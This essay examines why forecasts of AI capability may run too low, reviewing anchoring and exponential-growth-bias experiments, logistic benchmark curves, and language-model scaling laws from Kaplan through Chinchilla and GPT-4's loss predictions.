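# Anchoring and linear extrapolation in forecasts of AI capability, and the case for scaling arguments

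## The two errors and the proposed correction

Forecasts of AI capability are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do in the future. Some concern a number that anyone can check within a year, such as the best score on a mathematics test, and others the decade in which machines could do most paid work. Governments, companies and researchers plan around both kinds. Several well-known forecasts have turned out too low.

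People often blame errors in AI forecasts on two habits. The first is what psychologists call anchoring, in which forecasters start from what present systems can do and adjust too little. The second is linear extrapolation, in which they assume that progress adds the same amount in each period when the quantity in question multiplies. People who give this explanation usually propose reasoning from things that researchers can measure, above all training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

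The criticism of linear extrapolation is the older of the two. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that most long-range technology forecasts rest on an "intuitive linear" view. He reasoned that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and that people mostly remember recent experience, which covers only a short stretch.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil argues against anchoring. Frey and Osborne, in an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, assumed that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to write out the rules. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks whose rules nobody has written down. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do has no entry for question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.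 Both are cases of anchoring on a kind of system, and a bigger adjustment in the same direction would not have helped. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence. When AI cannot yet do a task at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so Erdil would reason from the task's difficulty and the resources it demands.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the most confident version of the correction. He advises anyone who keeps being surprised by AI to start "counting the OOMs", the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which compute and algorithms improve, and to trust the trendline. This conflicts somewhat with Erdil's warning against anchoring even on the present rate of change, since a trendline is a rate of change. The advice to "reason from scaling"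 therefore has at least two versions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The two errors can occur separately, and showing that forecasters make them does not establish that compute is a good basis for forecasts. Someone who expects next year's models to resemble this year's, with a few improvements, is anchoring without extrapolating a trend. An analyst may fit a straight line to ten years of compounding growth without anchoring on any single value. Even if every forecaster made both errors, compute could still be a poor guide, because nobody knows how much of it a given ability takes. Compute could also be the best guide available while forecasters' actual mistakes come from something else, such as a spending plan that nobody outside the company had seen. Ajeya Cotra reasoned from compute throughout in the 2020 Biological Anchors report. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective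 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the current boom but finds the report's central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible.

### Adding and multiplying

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and the public did notice. The later rise is a thousand times larger on an ordinary scale but the same size on a logarithmic one. Log-linear extrapolation continues the straight line on the logarithmic scale.

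If a quantity measures 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, a forecaster who repeats the last addition of 4 for five more years predicts 8 + 5 × 4 = 28. One who keeps doubling predicts 8 × 2⁵ = 256. An anchored forecaster, who starts from 8 and adjusts upward a little, might predict 12. If the doubling continues, 12 and 28 are both far too low, the first because the forecaster stayed too close to the current value and the second because the forecaster assumed the yearly increase would stay constant.

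The four numbers alone do not justify a forecast of 256, though. A cubic curve also passes exactly through 1, 2, 4 and 8, but it continues with 15, 26, 42, 64 and 93. A forecaster who prefers 256 needs a reason to think the quantity compounds, either a mechanism by which each year's growth builds on the last or a much longer record of growth by the same factor.

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course, compares two ways of extrapolating Britain's confirmed Covid cases from the end of February 2020. A straight line through the case counts rose by about 0.002 cases per million each day. A straight line through their logarithm fitted much better and predicted many more cases by the middle of March. The log-linear rule could not hold for long either, because with cases doubling perhaps every 4.5 days, the virus would have reached everyone in the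 world within four months. Steinhardt thinks that fast trends do run into limits, but that most people underestimate how long they last.

### A score with a ceiling

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A score cannot pass 100%, so neither rule works for long. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising slowly, then fast, then leveling off at a ceiling.

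Log-odds make such a curve easier to handle. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 5% has log-odds of about −2.94. If a system's log-odds rise at a steady rate, its score follows a logistic curve. Suppose a system starts at 5% and gains one unit of log-odds a year.

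| Year | Log-odds | Score | Line through years 0 and 1 | Line through years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | 5% | |
| 1 | −1.94 | 12.5% | 12.5% | |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% | 27.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 74% | 35% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.06 | 89% | 42.5% | 98% |

A forecaster who draws a line through the first two scores predicts 42.5% in year 5, less than half the true figure. Another, who extrapolates from the steep middle of the curve, predicts 98% in year 5 and about 122% in year 6. Linear extrapolation can therefore miss in either direction, depending on where along the curve the forecaster starts. Replacing the line with an exponential is even worse. The score grew by a factor of 2.5 in the first year, and repeating that factor gives 31% in year 2, 78% in year 3 and nearly 200% in year 4.

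Real scores behave much like this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares several curves on the record scores of 2020 to 2025. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 94% best fits the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit is an asymmetric curve related to the logistic, with a ceiling of 104%. No model can score 104%, which suggests that scores from the rising part of a curve only loosely determine its ceiling.

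In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the S-shaped curve to measure capability. They assumed that a model's score is a logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve, and they fitted these values to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that reducing capability to one number is crude. The formula does not include dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They then matched capability with time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By their conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year.

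The same progress is therefore straight on one scale, S-shaped on another and exponential on a third. Accusing someone of thinking linearly means little without naming the quantity. For example, extending a straight line through the capability index of Ho and colleagues is a linear extrapolation, but it gives an aggressive forecast.

### Scaling arguments and trends over time

A scaling argument predicts capability from compute or data, often using a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or compute). Predicting dates also requires a separate forecast of how fast the input will grow. A log-linear trend extrapolates capability directly over time, for example by assuming that the time horizon will grow by the same factor again because it did so last year. People tend to mistakenly call any forecast with a logarithmic axis a scaling argument, including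 these trends.

CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, classifies Cotra's report as "first-order forecasting", its term for continuing a trend. The label fits Cotra's projections of the price of compute and spending on it, but the report also needs a step from compute to ability, and critics dispute that step at least as much. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives an example with the same structure. In late February 2020, extrapolating the number of free intensive-care beds would have predicted little change. Extrapolating COVID-19 cases and then estimating their effect on the number of free beds would have given a much better forecast. This method works only when the forecaster has identified the right driver and knows roughly how it affects the outcome.

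AI progress depends on more than raw compute, because developers also find ways to get more out of each operation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) points out that predictions based on compute within existing model families are too low because they miss the algorithmic advances between families. Forecasts can account for these advances by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better algorithms roughly halve the compute required for a given task each year. At that rate, a developer who quadrupled training compute in a year would have eight times the effective compute.

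While inputs grow steadily, a trend over time and a scaling argument give much the same answer, which is probably why people confuse them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens when the inputs slow down. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, so that

growth rate of time horizon = k × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic gain).

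Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in the model implies that k is constant. The algorithmic gain comes from experiments, which also use compute, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If they do, the growth rate of the algorithmic gain is proportional in the long run to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total compute, everything in the bracket scales with total compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

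Whitfill and colleagues then put in OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. One-month tasks at 50% success then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the 2019 to 2025 trend would predict. At 80% success the delay is seven years. They call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the evidence for it is limited. They checked the formula on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line between the logarithms of compute and time horizon over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems took over enough of the research, the time horizon could keep growing at the same pace while compute growth slowed. But the two forecasts still differ, and the time-horizon curve alone cannot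 show whether 2029 or 2033 is closer.

### What different kinds of evidence can test

A forecast usually covers a range of possible outcomes. Its median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and its 90th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. A group's median forecast is the middle one when the forecasts are ranked by size. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen.

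Comparing outcomes with the forecasters' 10th and 90th percentiles tests for bias in one direction. If four in ten outcomes fall above the 90th percentiles and hardly any fall below the 10th, the forecasts were too low overall. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, and five misses that all depend on the same model release are only slightly stronger evidence.

Contests with dated questions score forecasts, usually over a year or two, but a score doesn't show why a forecast was low. To detect anchoring, an experimenter has to give people different starting values and check whether their estimates move toward those values. To detect linear extrapolation, the experimenter has to show people a compounding series and ask for the next values. Psychologists run both kinds of experiment in the laboratory, often with quantities unrelated to AI, so we can only guess whether their results apply to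 AI forecasters.

Whether the proposed correction works is a separate question. Training experiments can establish how much a model's performance depends on its compute. Researchers can also compare a scaling argument directly with a straight line or an S-curve in a back-test, where they fit each method to early data and score it on later data, though whoever designs the test already knows the outcome.

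People care most about long-range forecasts, but the evidence on them is the poorest. Surveys ask experts about milestones that may be decades away, so nobody can score the answers yet. Old published forecasts can be checked against what happened, but there are few of them and people remember the striking ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also separates the date when a capability exists from the date when it changes the economy, and only data on practical use bear on the second date. The report notes that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct.

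## Laboratory experiments on anchoring and growth

Psychologists began running experiments on both errors in the 1970s, mostly with students as participants. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known study of anchoring. Participants estimated percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each question, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

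The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it had on the estimates was a mistake. Current AI capabilities, however, are good evidence about next year's capabilities, and a forecaster should probably start from them. The wheel study shows that estimates stay close to a starting value, but not how far a forecaster should move from an informative one.

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants produced the starting value themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both products equal 40,320. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending product and 512 for the ascending one, about 6% and 1% of the correct value.

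Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upward from the result. Someone who gets through three numbers has 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 in the descending order but only 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 in the ascending order. Both groups guessed too low, and the group with the ascending order guessed lower, as expected if people adjust too little.

This experiment connects anchoring with compounding. When a quantity grows by multiplication, its early values are tiny compared with its later ones, so a forecaster who starts from the early values must adjust by a large amount. An adjustment that would be more than enough for a sum is far too small for a product. A low forecast of a compounding series could therefore come from anchoring on the early values or from treating the growth as additive.

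Anchoring can also make forecasts too high. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles to a bet with a 50% chance of winning. The chance of drawing seven reds is 48%. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust down too little. Likewise, they overestimate the chance that a plan with many necessary steps will succeed. Suppose an AI capability needs five independent advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by some date. The chance of getting all five by then is about 33%, so a forecaster who anchors on 80% will expect the capability too soon.

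Tversky and Kahneman also attribute overconfidence at least partly to anchoring. When people gave 1st and 99th percentiles for an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside that range about 30% of the time instead of the expected 2%. They apparently start from their best estimate and adjust too little in either direction. An outcome above a forecaster's 90th percentile may therefore mean only that the range was too narrow.

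### Continuing a series that compounds

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the future size of a quantity that compounds. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reviews the research on it, which goes back to a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria. They showed participants an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974, either as a curve or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some participants to predict the index for 1979 by intuition, and others to say when it would reach 25,000 if nobody did anything to stop it. The correct answer was about 25,000 for the first group and 1979 for the second.

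In some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Neither asking for all five future years in turn nor showing the curve improved the estimates.

Hanjo Hamann criticized this experiment in 2022 because the five numbers do not follow an exact exponential function and because pollution does not have to grow exponentially, so participants could make other assumptions about its future. The irregularity is slight, since each number is between 2.3 and 2.9 times the one before. The point about pollution is harder to dismiss. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but think the later research remains valid without the original study.

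Some of that research avoids Hamann's problem by telling people the growth rate. One study, quoted in Mother Jones (2009), asked how large an economy would be after growing 5% a year for 25 years. The answer is about 3.4 times its original size. Around 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half and twice the true value.

How people arrive at such low numbers is disputed. In a 1977 paper, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the answers with a simple formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people continue it as if the factor were

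α × e^(βb).

Here β is the share of the growth exponent that a person takes into account, and α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the pollution series b is 1, so the index grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year. If α is 1 and β is 0.20, a person assumes it grows by a factor of only about 1.22 a year. That person predicts an index of about 400 five years ahead, while continuing the series exactly gives about 22,000. With a β of 0.04, the prediction is about 180.

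Exponential growth bias can produce a worse forecast than linear extrapolation, as it did here. The index rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 in each of five more years gives 613. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, argue that people do not extrapolate linearly. When participants predicted one year at a time, they multiplied by a constant at every step, which is the correct rule, but used the wrong constant.

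Other participants do seem to think linearly. When Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people to describe their reasoning about economic growth, about a third had multiplied the yearly rate by the number of years. For 5% over 25 years, this gives an economy 2.25 times as large. Some started with the same multiplication and then added an amount for compounding, often too small. This looks much like anchoring on a linear extrapolation, so a single calculation can contain both errors. The rest guessed or calculated incorrectly.

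Wagenaar and Timmers also tested whether a fuller record of the past helps. They gave 128 psychology students series that covered the same growth with three, five or seven numbers. For example, some saw 3, 20 and 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighboring numbers, which shrink when more numbers fill the same interval. The students who saw fewer numbers were more willing to give a large answer, but no more sensitive to the growth rate. If the result applies to AI, someone who follows every model release could expect less progress than someone who checks every two years.

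Exponential growth bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that more biased households borrow more and save less, after controlling for many other household characteristics. They argue that the bias explains why people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan, given its other terms, and the future value of an investment. These findings are correlations, and households that differ in bias may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Still, the findings suggest that people make this error even when their own money is at stake.

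Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The growth was in the news every day, but the average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did, so the errors probably came from people's existing beliefs about the virus as well as their arithmetic.

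### Trend damping

When people forecast from a graph, they tend to continue a rising series less steeply than its past trend and to predict values that are too high for a falling one. Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis described this effect, known as trend damping, in 1989. It could result from anchoring on the last point of the graph or from a belief that trends usually weaken.

Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers (2013) favor the second explanation. Many processes that look exponential are the early part of a logistic curve, so someone who expects growth to slow will often be right. Harvey and Reimers also found the opposite error with shallow trends, which people continue too steeply. Staying too close to the last point cannot cause this error. People would make it if they had a typical rate of growth in mind and pulled every forecast toward that rate.

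This defense works better for forecasts of real events than for the experiments on exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar asked participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend. Some may have allowed for a slowdown anyway, since it is hard to set aside what one knows about the world. But people also underestimate compound interest at a fixed rate, which never levels off. And participants in the first study by Lammers and colleagues estimated past case counts, so expectations about a future slowdown should not have affected their answers.

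Changing the scale of a graph also changes people's forecasts. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) reports an experiment in which 521 participants extrapolated linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. The error was smaller on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster with good reasons to expect growth to slow should expect the same slowdown on either scale.

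Even when a limit exists, people can misjudge when growth will reach it. In another experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, small squares representing duckweed spread exponentially across a pond on a computer screen, and participants predicted when the squares would cover it. Teichman and Zamir conclude more generally that people who underestimate growth in a closed space overestimate how long it will take to fill. Benchmark scores have a limit too, and a forecaster may correctly predict that they will level off but expect it to happen years later than it does.

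A flatter forecast of a real AI trend is therefore not necessarily an error. Whether it was too flat depends on how long the trend lasted, which experiments with made-up series cannot determine.

### Remedies

There is fairly good evidence that logarithmic graphs improve predictions when the task is to continue a curve. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each made predictions from 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the graphs had a linear scale and the epidemic was at an advanced stage. On a logarithmic scale, their predictions were close to the correct values. Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, and people are good at continuing straight lines.

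People are better at extending a line on a logarithmic graph than at understanding what it means. The economist Irving Fisher campaigned for these graphs in 1917 and believed that they never mislead anyone who is used to them. LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) reports an experiment that showed different people the same data on different scales, and argues that neither the public nor specialized scientists get used to the logarithmic scale. A reader may continue the line correctly without noticing that the next centimeter stands for a tenfold increase. The graph also makes it easy for a forecaster to assume that the line will continue instead of finding out whether it will.

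Stating growth as a doubling time is a simpler remedy. Growth of 26% a month is the same as doubling every three months, but only the doubling time makes it easy to see that a year brings four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares the two ways of stating growth and finds much less bias with doubling times.

Participants in the same study also estimated how much difference slower growth would make, and they vastly underestimated it. Showing them doubling times instead of growth rates reduced this error too, but did not remove it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* checks whether exponential growth bias alone explains the error by comparing each person's estimate with the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth. The estimate was smaller than that difference for 66% of the people who saw growth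 rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times.

Exponential growth bias can make forecasts too high as well as too low. A quantity that quadruples every year grows 1,024-fold in five years, while one that doubles every year grows 32-fold. Anyone who underestimates that difference will expect too much when growth slows, as in the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled.

Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people forecast exponential growth better when it is presented as a decline. Rising prices, for instance, can be shown as the shrinking amount of gasoline that a dollar buys. They showed 35 students numerical series that fell exponentially, and the typical student took 54% to 65% of the exponent into account, compared with about 20% for rising series. The best quarter of the students were about right, but the worst quarter hardly improved. The gain was smaller with graphs.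 One reason for the improvement is that a falling series covers most of its range at the start, so the numbers shown are already close to the answer and anchoring on them causes less error. A forecaster of AI could do something similar by following the price of a fixed amount of computation.

Lammers and colleagues tested whether instruction corrects the error. In their second study, they told some participants that the number of American patients was doubling every three days and that people often forget that the virus spreads faster every day. These participants' estimates followed the true curve more closely but still understated the growth. The instruction combined a warning with a fact about the growth rate, so it is unclear which helped.

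Their third study separates the two better. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number.

Wagenaar and Sagaria had found no benefit from predicting year by year. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more receptive in March 2020 because the virus threatened them personally and dominated the news. It seems at least as likely that the participants in the Lammers study had an easier task, because each step covered exactly one doubling and they only had to multiply by two. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work out the growth factor themselves. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*,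 also reports that short educational prompts reduced the bias during the pandemic.

Feedback works very well when it is immediate. Teichman and Zamir describe an experiment in which people predicted the next value of a series 100 times and saw the correct answer after each prediction. They became very accurate. When people had to predict two values before seeing the answers, the average error was still small, but about ten times as large as when they predicted one. Few AI forecasters get feedback like this, because most of their questions take months or years to resolve.

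Other obvious remedies have done little. Prizes for accuracy made people spend more time on their estimates without improving them, and raising the possible reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. In one experiment, people told to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people allowed neither. Financial education can change decisions made soon afterward, but a meta-analysis of 201 effects found almost no change in the long run.

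*Anchoring and Adjustment*, a forum post on the research, notes that people still anchor even when experimenters tell them not to. It recommends discarding an implausible first guess and then briefly considering a value that is clearly wrong in the other direction. For an AI forecast, this could mean picturing a year with no progress and a year with ten times the usual amount before choosing a number.

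### Expertise

Knowledge of mathematics helps somewhat. Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics made smaller errors. According to Teichman and Zamir, advanced economics and business students who had taken relevant courses showed less exponential growth bias than other students, but still showed some. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, yet they made the error anyway. Tversky and Kahneman observed that experienced researchers, when thinking intuitively, have the same biases as other people.

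Experience with a particular kind of growth may matter more than general training. Israelis estimated the effects of inflation better than Canadians did, possibly because they had lived through hyperinflation and seen its effects every month. Someone who has worked with training compute for years may have developed a similar feel for its growth, but that feel may not extend to quantities they rarely see, such as the revenue of AI companies.

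*Misperception of Exponential Growth* finds that participants who were paid for correct answers strongly overestimated how accurate their estimates were. It distinguishes arithmetical problems, which a calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works, which can lead someone to enter the wrong formula.

None of these experiments was about AI. Their strength is that the experimenters controlled which starting value, scale or instruction each group received, so they can attribute the differences in the answers to it. That control depends on simple tasks with a known answer. The students had between 5 and 30 seconds for the task in several of the experiments, and someone else had chosen the series and its growth rule.

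Professional AI forecasters have spreadsheets, logarithmic graphs and weeks to think, so they are unlikely to miscalculate eight doublings, and the experiments give little reason to think they would. The hard part for them is choosing which quantity to follow and judging whether it will keep compounding. They could still anchor in making those choices, for instance on last year's growth rate or on a figure in the question, but these experiments did not test that.

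## Training experiments that predict performance from compute

Companies that train large language models have to choose which quantity to track before they pay for a full-size run, which can take months and cost more than a hundred million dollars. Developers train many small models, measure each one, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the value for the large model, because training ten large models to find the best design would take too long and cost too much. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes teams that commit a year of a computing cluster's time based on such a curve.

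The curve usually predicts loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher feeds in the first three words, looks up the probability the model gave "chocolate" and takes its negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss (4 and 2 in these cases), so log-perplexity is another name for loss. Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of the training data.

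### The formula and its corrections

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss follows a power law. Multiplying a model's size, data or compute by a given factor reduced the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as nothing else limited the model. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and some of the lines they found extended over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute, used as well as possible, cut the loss by about 11%.

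The 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. It found that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, several companies built models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

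Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on infinite text would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited text. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

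Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on the MMLU exam.

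*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the earlier advice to technical details. Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of its compute count, used too long a warm-up at the start of training, and not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. Such details distort small runs the most, and extrapolation magnifies the distortion, so the 2020 advice was wrong even though the lines behind it were very straight. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model about 155 times larger, while growing the model and the training text equally makes it about 32 times larger.

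The formula also shows what more compute buys. Training takes about C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and it follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and the reducible loss falls as

C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. A hundred times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.154), which is about 0.49. Starting from Chinchilla, this gives:

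| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100× | 560 billion | 17.5 trillion | 0.122 | 1.81 |
| 10,000× | 4.5 trillion | 219 trillion | 0.060 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss, but the total loss falls by only 6% the first time and 3% the second. The formula does not predict what a model can do at a total loss of 1.75 that it could not do at 1.81, so these small declines do not show whether progress has nearly stopped, even though they make it look that way.

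The fitted values were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They noticed the problem partly because the original margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

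With the new exponents, increasing compute 100-fold multiplies the reducible loss by 0.44 instead of 0.49, a small change. The new value of E matters more for long extrapolations. In the table, the loss at 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute is 1.75, but according to the corrected fit, the lowest possible loss for this kind of model is 1.82.

These figures all assume that developers divide their compute in the best way for training, but they often do not. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may train it on far more text than the formula recommends. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta's smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900. The formula also assumes that all the text is new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeating text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, but further repetition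 soon stops helping.

### Predicting GPT-4

Most scaling laws describe models that already exist, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions that the company made before it knew the results. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c has the same role as E, to the losses of smaller models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction matched closely. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

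OpenAI also predicted performance on actual tasks, specifically the share of programming problems in the HumanEval test that GPT-4 would solve. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one graphed in the report. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

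This is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterward, although outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of when it recorded the predictions. The 15 missing problems are a more serious limitation. The method worked on problems that the small models sometimes solved, but if they almost never solve a problem, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Erdil described the same situation for tasks that AI cannot yet do.

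The smaller models gave a misleading trend on "hindsight neglect", a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision, given the odds. In the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, apparently because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 got every question right, so a forecaster who continued the downward trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

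### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes many abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper calls these abilities emergent. GPT-3 models' scores on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

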